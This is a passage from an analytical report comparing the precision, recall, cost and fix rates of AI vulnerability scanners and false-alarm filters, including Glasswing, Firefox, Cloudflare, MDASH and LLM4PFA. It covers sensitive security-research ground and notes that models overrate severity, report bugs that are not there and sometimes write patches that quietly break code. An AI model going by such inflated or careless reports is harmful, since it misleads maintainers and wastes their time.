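The top row accounts for 63% of all false alarms, but that share describes AI auditors poorly. IRIS with GPT-4 produced 1,640 of the 3,734 alarms, partly because it marked `Map.put()`, a common Java command that stores a value in memory, as dangerous. The researchers also checked possible causes in a fixed order, starting with this one, and assigned each alarm to the first that applied, so the row includes alarms with several causes. The share is 42% among Claude Code's false alarms, and most of the rest come from reading too little of the program or misreading how it runs.

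In one such case, Claude Code reported that a Linux function could return after an error without releasing memory it had allocated, but the function that called it releases the memory when that happens. In a report on the text editor vim, a language model combined two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. No working copy of vim contains both, so the reported sequence of events couldn't occur.

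Contrast Security found a similar error in one of the false SQL injection reports from its $315 scan. The function inserted text into a database command, but the text was a constant in the program that no visitor could change.

Some false alarms occur because the code doesn't contain the facts needed to rule them out, so reading it more carefully wouldn't help. Semgrep, the company that makes the rule-based tool of the same name, also sells an AI auditor that combines rules with a language model. Its *Operationalizing AI-Powered Detection* (2026) describes a customer whose back-office staff could open certain sensitive records. The auditor kept reporting this as a flaw until the customer told it in writing that the access was intentional.

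Li and colleagues attribute Codex's low rate to the effort it spent on each alert. Codex averaged 32 commands per reported alert, compared with 21 for Claude Code. But an agent that investigates many suspicions and drops most of them will also run many commands per reported alert. The figure may therefore reflect how much evidence Codex needed before reporting an alert, as well as how thoroughly it investigated.

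### Cheap scans, dear reading

Codex cost an average of $5.38 in model fees per live project and took 15 minutes. Claude Code cost $9.67 and took 13 minutes. Among research tools, RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged $173 per project and reached $1,248 on one, and LLMDFA with GPT-4 averaged 33 hours. Rule-based tools have no model fees, and CodeQL averaged 21 minutes.

Codex cost more per alert than Claude Code, at $2.93 compared with $1.77, but less per real flaw once the cost of reading the alerts is included. At the imaginary project's $37.50 per alert, Codex's 44 alerts cost $1,650 to read and its scans cost $129, or about $51 per real flaw. Claude Code's 131 alerts cost $4,913 to read and its scans cost $232, or about $184 per real flaw. Codex's precision of 80% and Claude Code's of 21% are both well above the imaginary project's break-even precision of 1.9%. If each alert took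 a working day to check, as some of curl's reports do, break-even would be 30%, and only Codex's alerts would still be worth checking.

### Why a list of known flaws understates precision

Codex's precision was 46% on the known flaws and 80% on the live projects. The base rate would suggest higher precision in the first test, where every project contained at least one vulnerability. The scoring probably explains the gap. In the first test, an alert in a vulnerable file counted as false unless it matched the published flaw, even if it described another real one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and chose the scoring rule to keep the work manageable.

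An alert counts as correct against a list only if it is real and someone has already put the flaw on the list. So

measured precision = true precision × share of the real finds that are on the list

If 80% of a tool's alerts are real but only half of those flaws are on the test's list of known flaws, the measured precision is 40%. The better a tool is at finding flaws that people have missed, which is what buyers want most, the more the test understates its precision.

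*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured how far precision against a list of known bugs can fall below the share of findings that are valid. It covered bugs of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities, in 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The list held 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. None of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, exceeded 8.1% precision against it. A panel of AI judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug by running the code, then examined 100 findings from each of nine models and judged about 85% of them valid. A person who graded 180 of these findings without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 that neither had marked inconclusive.

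Measured precision was about 7% and true precision about 85%, so only about one in twelve of the real bugs the agents found was on the list. Some of the others will be added later, because maintainers hadn't finished fixing the old code. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect tool, which reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

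By the same estimate, maintainers would fix only 21% to 27% of the agents' findings within ten years at their current pace. Agents reported relatively many arithmetic and comparison errors, whereas maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle certain inputs. Most of the agents' findings are correct, but Google would count many of them as effective false positives because maintainers would not fix them.

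Scoring against the list also hid differences between models. The panel upheld 64% to 73% of the findings from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, compared with 89% to 95% for the other six models. Against the list, all nine scored between 4.8% and 8.1%, so a team choosing a tool by that score would see a difference of about three points when the real gap is around 25.

### Semgrep's benchmark

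Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), published in June, reports a benchmark of the company's own product, Semgrep Multimodal. The product uses rules to list every place in the code worth examining, then has a language model judge them one at a time. Semgrep compared it with two models working from a carefully tuned prompt and with Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner. Semgrep's own researchers established which flaws the test projects contained. The last column adds the cost of reading alerts at $37.50 each:

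| Method | Precision | Recall | Model fees per real flaw | Fees and reading per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, tuned prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 | $53 |
| GPT-5.5, tuned prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 | $55 |
| Claude Security, Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 | $132 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 | $55 |

The difference in recall between Semgrep Multimodal and the same model with a prompt matters much more than the difference in fees. Out of 100 real flaws, Semgrep Multimodal would find about 31 more. At $2,000 each, those are worth $62,000, and reading the extra alerts would cost about $1,700. Semgrep presents its fee of $0.62 as an advantage over the prompted model's $0.77, but the 15 cents hardly matter beside more than $50 of reading.

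Semgrep sells the winning product, and the size of the product's lead depends on how well Semgrep prompts the models it tests against. In earlier tests, the product found seven to eight times as many real flaws as the model alone. In June the ratio fell to 3.5, because Semgrep had improved the prompt, which roughly doubled the models' recall. The product also lost its lead in precision. In May, Semgrep had reported a "false positive rate", apparently meaning the share of alerts that were false, of 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone and 19% for its own system. In June, the prompted Opus 4.8 was slightly more precise than Semgrep's product.

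Semgrep also says that its findings vary less from scan to scan, since the rules pick the same places each time and only the model's judgement can change. That is plausible, but neither post gives a figure for it. According to the May post, re-examining only the code changed since the last scan cut false alerts by 90%. This should help a team that scans weekly, but not one auditing a project for the first time.

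Researchers with no product in the comparison have also found that models are better at judging code than at choosing where to look. Paina and colleagues asked agents to audit a whole project at once, and the agents found under 1% of the listed bugs. Dividing the project into small groups of files raised recall about tenfold. In *REVELIO*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had cheap models read every source file in 100 projects and a stronger model try to trigger the suspected flaws. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the system found 175 vulnerabilities, while Claude Code with the more capable Opus 4.7 found 55 at a similar cost.

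### Three scanners that agreed on 5%

The vendor Contrast Security reported in May 2026 that the three AI scanners in its cost comparison on a 50,000-line application agreed on only 3 of their 59 distinct findings (5%). Another 42 were each reported by only one scanner. The scanners were the simple scan and the specialised agents, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Security with Opus 4.7.

These counts can't come from the three scans whose fees Contrast published, because those scans returned 63 findings in total, and 59 distinct findings with this much overlap would require 79. Contrast may have pooled several scans. Contrast Security repeated the 5% figure, without the numbers behind it, on the page for its *AppSec Overflow 2026* (2026). Markovic (2026) then reported it to a wider audience in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*.

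Contrast takes the low agreement as a sign that each scanner misses real flaws that the others catch. This is partly right, since the simple scan missed two real flaws that the others caught. But the 5% figure also counts false alarms, and scanners that raise different false alarms will disagree even if they find the same real flaws. Codex and Claude Code overlapped substantially on Li and colleagues' known flaws, so most of the disagreement in Contrast's test probably came from false alarms and borderline findings. The specialised agents also limited the overlap by reporting few findings.

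Contrast also ran each scanner repeatedly on the same code. Three runs with Sonnet 4.6 returned 45, 47 and 47 findings, but only 6 of about 35 distinct problems (17%) appeared in all three runs. With Opus, 7 of about 28 (25%) appeared every time. A team that compared only the number of findings would wrongly conclude that the scanner was consistent.

### Tests of newer models

Models newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 find more flaws. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of language models in vulnerability research, concludes that agents, including those built on open-weight models, can now find and validate flaws at expert level without human help.

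Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight recent models on 265 changes to programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change had introduced a vulnerability that people discovered later. The agents saw the change and the rest of the code, but no hint of the flaw. To get credit, an agent had to explain the vulnerability's cause correctly.

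| Model | Flaws found (of 265) | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 (78%) | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 (76%) | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 (75%) | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 (74%) | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 (59%) | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 (56%) | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 (55%) | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 (32%) | $3.33 |

With the same agent software and effort setting, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed and missed only 4 that GPT-5.6 sol had found. All eight models together found 242 flaws and missed 23. Recall was about one half for logic errors and nearly three quarters for memory errors. These figures aren't comparable with Li and colleagues' 60% to 80%, because reviewing a change, which shows the agent where to look, is easier than auditing a whole project.

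The scoring rule matters because in 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in the file that contained the flaw. A nine-line change to curl, for example, left a pointer to memory that the program later releases. All eight agents reported the right file, but four said the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the reverse. A test that checks only the location would credit such reports, and a maintainer who followed them might fix the wrong thing.

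Stricter scoring rules give much lower numbers. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu et al., 2026) required an agent to locate both where an attacker's input enters and where it does harm, each to within five lines. It tested three open-weight models in three agent programs on the 31 hardest of 184 published vulnerabilities. The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, found 7 of the 31, even though the agents had the published description of each flaw.

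Yang and colleagues didn't measure precision, since every change in their test contained a listed flaw and might also have contained unlisted ones. They tested a security add-on for Codex, which lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall from 56% to 48%, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security-focused software for Claude raised Opus 5.5's recall by about 8 percentage points, but it also produced more findings to read and raised the median cost roughly tenfold.

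## What large-scale AI scans of real software found

Large scans of real software show how many alerts people check, how many turn out to be real and how many lead to a fix. Unlike controlled tests, they reveal little about the flaws they missed.

### High and critical findings in May 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 organisations got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model later used to audit curl, so that they could scan their own software. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had 23,019 candidates from them. A candidate here is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it. Claude rated 6,202 of them high or critical, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the counts for that group at each later stage:

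| Stage (high and critical only, 22 May) | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude rated high or critical | 6,202 | |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Judged valid and also high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

The 530 reports include about 175 that Anthropic sent without checking, as it sometimes does when maintainers ask for raw findings, so they aren't a subset of the 1,094 confirmed findings. Another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities at this severity were waiting to be sent.

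Anthropic gives three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 flaws. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was still left. Some also fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses a few. Finally, maintainers are overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only flaws already patched, as seems likely, it is too short, because the slowest fixes weren't finished yet.

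### What the 90.6% measures

The 90.6% precision was measured on 1,752 findings, a sample large enough that chance alone would move the figure by only a point or two. The main doubts are about how Anthropic picked the findings and who judged them.

Claude had rated all 1,752 high or critical, so the figure doesn't cover the 16,817 candidates that Claude considered less serious. It may not hold for the 4,450 unchecked high and critical candidates either, because the firms could have received the clearest cases first. Anthropic projects nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities from the scan by assuming that the unchecked candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones. If the rate for the unchecked ones were half as high, the total would be about 2,500.

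Anthropic chose the six outside firms that did most of the checking, and did a small part itself. The firms reproduce each problem, so they are unlikely to accept a flaw that Claude invented. They are less able to judge whether a real bug counts as a vulnerability, because that depends on what the project promises its users. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities to curl's maintainers as confirmed, and they accepted only one.

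Anthropic acknowledges this, since the firms judge each report before the maintainers see it. It recommends treating the number as one proxy for impact and considers the patch count more reliable, though slower to appear.

Even with these doubts, the 1,752 checks show that false alarms were not the programme's bottleneck. The firms confirmed 1,587 findings and rejected 165, so a model that never raised a false alarm would have spared them less than a tenth of their checks. The imaginary project, by contrast, had 200 false alerts and only 16 real ones.

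### All severities in November 2026

Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November counts findings of every severity and includes other Claude models, so its numbers don't continue the May table:

| Stage (all severities, 2 November) | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
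| Reported to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Reports to which a maintainer responded | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had rejected only 367 candidates, or 1% of the total. About 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, had neither gone through a firm's review nor reached a maintainer. One person would need about seven working years to check them at half an hour each, or more than a century at a working day each, which is closer to the time curl's maintainers spend on a report. The backlog was also growing, since the list had gained nearly 15,000 candidates since 22 May while the firms had reviewed at most about 4,600 more.

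Of the 6,009 findings the firms had judged valid, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after a review. Anthropic attributes this backlog to limited capacity, though some of the remaining findings will be duplicates that don't need reporting.

Of the 5,087 reports that reached maintainers, 3,225 (63%) had not been checked by a firm, so maintainers do the triage. According to the dashboard, these reports may contain false positives. The 94.2% precision that Anthropic shows for firm-reviewed findings doesn't apply to them. The count of 3,635 responses doesn't show how many reports were correct either, because it can include rejections.

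The November totals for reports and responses were lower than October's. Anthropic explains that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its other findings. Maintainers had therefore wasted some of their time reading about flaws Anthropic had already reported to them.

The 629 patches are 12% of the reports, which were spread over 680 projects. This is a minimum, because Anthropic can miss a fix that a maintainer makes quietly. The percentage also counts every flaw equally, though a few severe flaws could justify a lot of checking. One patched flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices and that Wu and colleagues used in their recall test. Mythos built an attack that forges certificates, so a criminal could put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Another published flaw, in the chat server Rocket.Chat, let an attacker bypass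 the login and gain administrator rights.

### VulnCheck's cross-check

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a hash, a long number computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered them.

About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared this ledger with Anthropic's headline figures. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. At the time Anthropic had 26,153 candidates, and 2,736 of them were in the ledger:

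| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked as fixed | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Because the ledger held more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, Garrity questioned the 91.4% precision that Anthropic then gave. The withdrawals don't really conflict with that figure. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts the finding, when it learns that the issue was already known, or when someone edits the details, which gives the finding a new hash and a new entry. Some of the 245 withdrawn entries were therefore real flaws that remained in the ledger under another entry. Fixes also lag behind reports by weeks or months. Testing the precision figure would require the reason for each withdrawal, but withdrawn entries that Anthropic had not yet revealed showed only a hash and a date.

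Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, over twice the 202 that the ledger marked as fixed. The separate lists of published advisories didn't match the main ledger either, with 70 CVE numbers in one and 82 in the other. Anthropic's published definitions don't explain these gaps. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that people didn't review it enough.

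Among findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated for severity, Claude put 91.5% in the top two levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity concludes that Claude overestimates severity, probably because it relies on generic judgement rather than instructions from someone who knows how to score flaws.

Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic selects findings. It gives priority to candidates that Claude rates high or critical, so the ledger includes both those Claude rated correctly and those it overrated. Candidates that Claude underrated mostly stay in the queue. Even if Claude's ratings were right on average, they would look too high in a sample selected by those ratings.

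But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the firms' ratings come from a similar selection. In May the firms agreed with Claude's high or critical rating on 69% of the findings they considered valid. In Garrity's sample, the maintainers agreed with that rating on at most 56% of the findings Claude gave it to, even if they never rated a finding higher than Claude did. Maintainers were stricter than the reviewers Anthropic hired, as one would expect from people who know how their software is used and have to write the advisory.

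Delays in reporting also make some findings redundant. Garrity counted 18 flaws that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expects more such cases as unreported findings age and other researchers find the same flaws.

### Schneier's doubts

In April 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier was impressed by the Firefox results, and Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called the count "an extraordinary number". By 8 June he had become sceptical about Glasswing as a whole. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

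Anthropic's update of 22 May, which Schneier was discussing, had already given the reasons for the low number of patches. The results at Firefox support the argument about capacity, because Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws found by the same model within weeks once it had assigned enough people. Publishing the missing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The hashes in the ledger partly make up for the missing details. They can prove that Anthropic had a particular finding by a certain date, but not that the finding is correct, so outsiders still have to take Anthropic's word for the precision of its unpublished findings.

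Schneier also dismissed the idea that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, without giving evidence in the post. Mozilla's count seems to be only partial evidence against him. Mythos led to 271 fixes and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 to 22, but Mozilla had also greatly improved the software around the model between the two scans, so the twelvefold increase isn't due to the model alone. When Cloudflare ran other leading models in the same setup as Mythos, they found a fair number of the same bugs but usually stopped before working out whether an attacker could use them.

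### Firefox

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla found by scanning the browser with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the scan ran many copies of the model in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each looking for bugs in one file. The model had to write a test case and run it in the browser, so it could discard suspected bugs it couldn't reproduce. Further steps removed known issues, tracked the bugs and passed them to engineers.

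In earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they produced too many false positives for Mozilla to expand the work. Mozilla doesn't report how many candidates its engineers rejected in the later scan, so outsiders can't calculate the scan's precision. The figure of 271 is still firmer than a count of alerts or of findings that a reviewer considered valid, because it counts fixes.

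People and fuzzers had missed some of the flaws for many years. One bug in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, was 20 years old. Another appeared only when a web page had a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number in the browser's layout code. Mozilla writes that it has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos can't, but Mythos may still miss many individual flaws of each kind.

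Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla generally bases the rating on the type of memory error, without testing whether an attacker could exploit it. It assumes that any such error might be exploitable with enough effort, which saves time and avoids wrongly dismissing a dangerous flaw. Most of the 180 would not be enough on their own to take over Firefox, because the browser isolates each website in a separate process. Curl's maintainers require a realistic way to do harm before they call a bug a vulnerability, so they would probably have accepted fewer. The two projects' counts therefore differ partly because of policy and partly because the software is different.

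Counting CVE numbers would give yet another total, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself. For Firefox 150, it put 316 of them, including some found by other methods, under three CVE numbers.

Fixing the flaws took much more work than finding them. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Its AI pipeline found about four fifths of the 423, outsiders reported 41, and fuzzing and other internal methods found roughly 37. More than 100 people contributed code, while others reviewed patches, triaged bugs, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

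### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, also scanned its own code with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team considered the share of false alarms better than that of human testers.

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published four days earlier, describes a scan of more than 50 of the company's code repositories but gives neither figure. Cloudflare tuned the system to report too much so that it would miss less. About 50 agents at a time each looked for one type of attack in a small part of the code. A separate agent then tried to disprove each finding, and other steps merged duplicates and traced whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw.

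The comparison with human testers therefore depends on where in this process Cloudflare counted false alarms. Before the checking steps, the company expects plenty of noise, because models asked to find bugs will report some even when the code has none, and their tentative findings vastly outnumber the solid ones. After those steps, a low share of false alarms would reflect the performance of the whole system, and the comparison would be between filtered AI output and human reports whose error rate Cloudflare hasn't published. Although the claim may well be true, a team can't use it to plan a budget.

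Cloudflare also saw consistently more false positives in languages such as C and C++, where the programmer manages memory directly. Li and colleagues found the opposite. Both of their coding agents raised proportionally fewer false positives in C and C++ than in Java. Li and colleagues tested for only one type of flaw in each project, so both results may be right.

When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. The company warns against patching faster by skipping a day of regression testing, which checks that old functions still work.

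### The MDASH pilot

In May 2026, Microsoft announced a scanning system codenamed MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness". According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), some of the system's developers came from the team that had won a US government contest for systems that find and repair bugs on their own. InfoQ (2026) reports that separate agents scan the code, debate the findings, validate them, remove duplicates and try to exploit the flaws.

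Microsoft reported strong early results for MDASH, its AI vulnerability scanner, saying that it had found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. These flaws were already known and may have been in the models' training data. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* describes a cleaner test on an unpublished driver that Microsoft uses in job interviews, where MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms. But the driver is small and full of flaws, so its base rate is far higher than that of Windows. Microsoft also announced 16 real Windows vulnerabilities, but did not publish how many candidates MDASH had flagged or what share were false.

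*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a later pilot in which the code-hosting site GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one raw finding in 20 became a report. That fraction isn't the scan's precision, because the filtering also removed duplicates.

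According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft security model did the first scan and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out a fix for each before anyone contacted the maintainers. This took an average of about two days per project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached a published release.

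The two days per project give a rough estimate of the checking cost. If one person spent those two days, the checking took about 96 hours, or one hour per report. If all seven researchers worked both days, it took 672 hours, or nearly seven hours per report. At the imaginary project's rate of $75 an hour, each report cost between $73 and $509, including the time spent on findings that the researchers rejected. Even the higher figure is well below the $2,000 that a real flaw is worth in that example.

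According to 商傳媒, a maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand before any repair could begin, and that reports with a verified suggestion were much faster to handle. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends entirely on how much time maintainers have.

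### How many candidates survive

The programmes publish different stages, so only part of the comparison is possible:

| Programme | Raw candidates | Checked by people | Passed on for fixing | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, high and critical, May | 6,202 | 1,752 | 530 | 75 (14% of those passed on) |
| Glasswing, all severities, November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |
| MDASH pilot | thousands | not published | 99 | 55 (56%) |
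| Firefox 150 | not published | not published | not published | 271 |
| Cloudflare | not published | not published | about 2,000 bugs found | not published |

Maintainers had fixed 1.7% of Glasswing's raw candidates by November and at most about 3% of the MDASH pilot's. Most Glasswing candidates were still awaiting review, while the pilot's team had deliberately dropped or merged nearly all of its raw findings. A low fix rate can therefore mean a noisy scanner or a long queue, and telling which requires the number of candidates that people checked and rejected. That number is small for Glasswing and isn't public for the pilot, and neither is the number of real flaws among the findings that the pilot's team dropped.

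Of the issues reported, 56% were fixed in the pilot, compared with 12% in Glasswing. A person had checked every pilot report, and each came with a suggested fix, whereas most of Glasswing's reports had not had an outside review. The pilot also had the advantage of covering six projects that already received money from a GitHub security fund, while Glasswing covered 680 projects in very different states of health.

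Vulnerabilities get patched faster when the code's owner runs the scan. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, its commercial scanner, used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Glasswing's reports by November. Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a round of private disclosure.

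## Filtering alerts and demanding proof

There are two usual ways to raise precision after detection. A filter, like the Cloudflare agent that tried to disprove each finding, drops the alerts it classifies as false before a person sees them. Proof by execution, which Mozilla required in its Firefox scan, keeps an alert only if the system can trigger the flaw in the running program. Both methods also discard some real flaws, which precision does not measure.

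### What a filter does to precision

Suppose a list of alerts has precision p, and a filter keeps a share k of the real flaws and drops a share d of the false alarms. Then

precision after filtering = p·k / (p·k + (1 − p)·(1 − d))

This has the same form as the formula for a tool's own precision, with p in place of the base rate, k in place of recall and 1 − d in place of the false positive rate. The version that is easier to do in one's head is

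real / false after = (real / false before) × k / (1 − d)

A filter's strength is k/(1 − d), where k is the share of real flaws it keeps and d is the share of false alarms it drops. The imaginary project's list has 16 real flaws and 200 false alarms. A filter that keeps 90% of the flaws and drops 90% of the false alarms has a strength of 9. It leaves 14.4 flaws and 20 false alarms, so precision rises from 7.4% to 42%. A filter that dropped alerts at random would have a strength of 1 and would shorten the list without improving precision.

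### 433 alerts at Tencent

Du and colleagues, who interviewed Tencent's reviewers about how long an alert takes to check, also tested filters there. They collected 433 alerts that the company's own static analyser had raised on its advertising software. Tencent's reviewers had judged 105 of them real and 328 false, a precision of 24%. The alerts covered three kinds of bug: using a null pointer, reaching outside an array and dividing by zero. The team ran every query three times and took the majority verdict. The counts below follow from the study's rounded percentages:

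| Filter | Real bugs kept (of 105) | False alarms left (of 328) | Precision | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 328 | 24% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain prompt | 88 | about 232 | 27% | 1.2 |
| LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 79 | 6 | 93% | 41 |
| LLM4PFA with DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 17 | 84% | 17 |
| LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 92 | 19 | 83% | 15 |

The plain prompt dropped 29% of the false alarms but also 16% of the real bugs, so it barely improved the list. LLM4PFA, which combines static analysis with a language model, did far better. With DeepSeek-R1 it kept 86% of the real bugs and dropped 95% of the false alarms, so the formula gives a precision of 0.24 × 0.86 / (0.24 × 0.86 + 0.76 × 0.05), or 84%. The GPT-4o version produced the cleanest list but lost 26 real bugs. Du and colleagues prefer the DeepSeek and Claude versions because companies mind a missed bug more than a false alarm.

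Across all methods and models, judging one alert cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 and took between 2 and 110 seconds. LLM4PFA with DeepSeek-R1 cost a quarter of a cent per alert, or about a dollar for the whole list. At Tencent's pace of ten minutes for a confirmed alert and twenty for a false one, people would need about 127 hours to review the original list and 21 hours to review the filtered one.

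The filter's main drawback is that it discarded 15 real bugs, which made up 4.6% of the 326 alerts it dropped. Whether a team can leave the dropped alerts unread depends on how much the missed bugs matter. Du and colleagues report that companies expect a recall of at least 90%, so they suggest that the filter replace only one of Tencent's two rounds of review.

Reviewers also miss real bugs, so comparing the filter with perfect reading is unfair. Suppose they recognised 70% of the real alerts in the original list and 88% in the filtered one, the rates at which radiologists recognised cancers when they were rare and when they were common. They would catch about 74 bugs without the filter and 79 with it. The difference is small, and real bugs weren't as rare at Tencent as cancers were in the clinic, but better recognition could largely make up for the 15 bugs lost to the filter.

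The 84% may be too optimistic for Tencent's everyday alerts. More than 90% of the alerts were false if we count the records that the team had to leave out, many of them for missing code. A filter of the same strength would raise a precision of 10% to about 65%, and it would probably be weaker on code that is partly missing.

### How the hybrid rules out a path

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe LLM4PFA in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis*. When a static analyser reports that a bad value could travel from one place in a program to another, often through several functions, LLM4PFA checks whether the program could really take that route.

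In one example from the LLM4PFA paper, CodeQL warned that a pointer in the Linux kernel named `tun_info` might be null when the program uses it. LLM4PFA first lists the conditions that decide whether execution reaches the dangerous line. Some must be true to get there, and others must be false because they would make the function return early. A language model then works out which values each variable in those conditions can have if the pointer is null. When a condition depends on another function, the model fetches and reads that function's code, for up to five rounds.

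The model next translates the conditions and values into a script for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. If the script fails, the model receives the error message and can try to repair the script up to three times. If Z3 finds that the statements contradict each other, the route is impossible and the filter drops the alert. Otherwise the filter moves to the next function on the route. In the kernel code, two variables are both true only if `tun_info` isn't null, and the code uses the pointer only if both are true, so a null pointer never reaches the line.

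The model only has to read short pieces of code, and Z3, which doesn't make logical errors, handles the logic. But Z3 can't detect a wrong input. If the model wrongly concludes that a variable is always positive, Z3 may rule out a path that the program can take, and the filter then drops a real bug. On 364 warnings from Linux, OpenSSL and the video library Libav, the hybrid dropped 3 of 45 real bugs and between 72% and 96% of the false alarms.

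At Tencent, filtering failed mostly on long, complex code. The alerts that every method misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with about 21 more conditional statements. The models also struggled with unusual syntax, pointer manipulation and deeply nested data structures. Most methods did best on division by zero, where the bugs follow a simple pattern, and worst on null pointers, where a false alarm often depends on a long chain of conditions.

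### The same filter on different kinds of flaw

Tencent's three kinds of bug all depend on whether a bad value can reach a certain line of code. Security flaws are more varied. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter on security alerts from CodeQL. For each alert, the filter gives a language model the data's route through the code and a short list of rules for that type of flaw, covering risky patterns and harmless ones that look similar. The model must answer in a fixed format, using only the evidence supplied.

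The team tried ten models on 58 alerts from seven open-source Java projects, 23 of them real. The paper treats a false alarm as the thing to detect, so its "recall" is the share of false alarms dropped. Converted to the terms used here, four of the results are:

| Model in ZeroFalse | False alarms dropped (of 35) | Real flaws lost (of 23) | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 | 88% |
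| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 | 82% |
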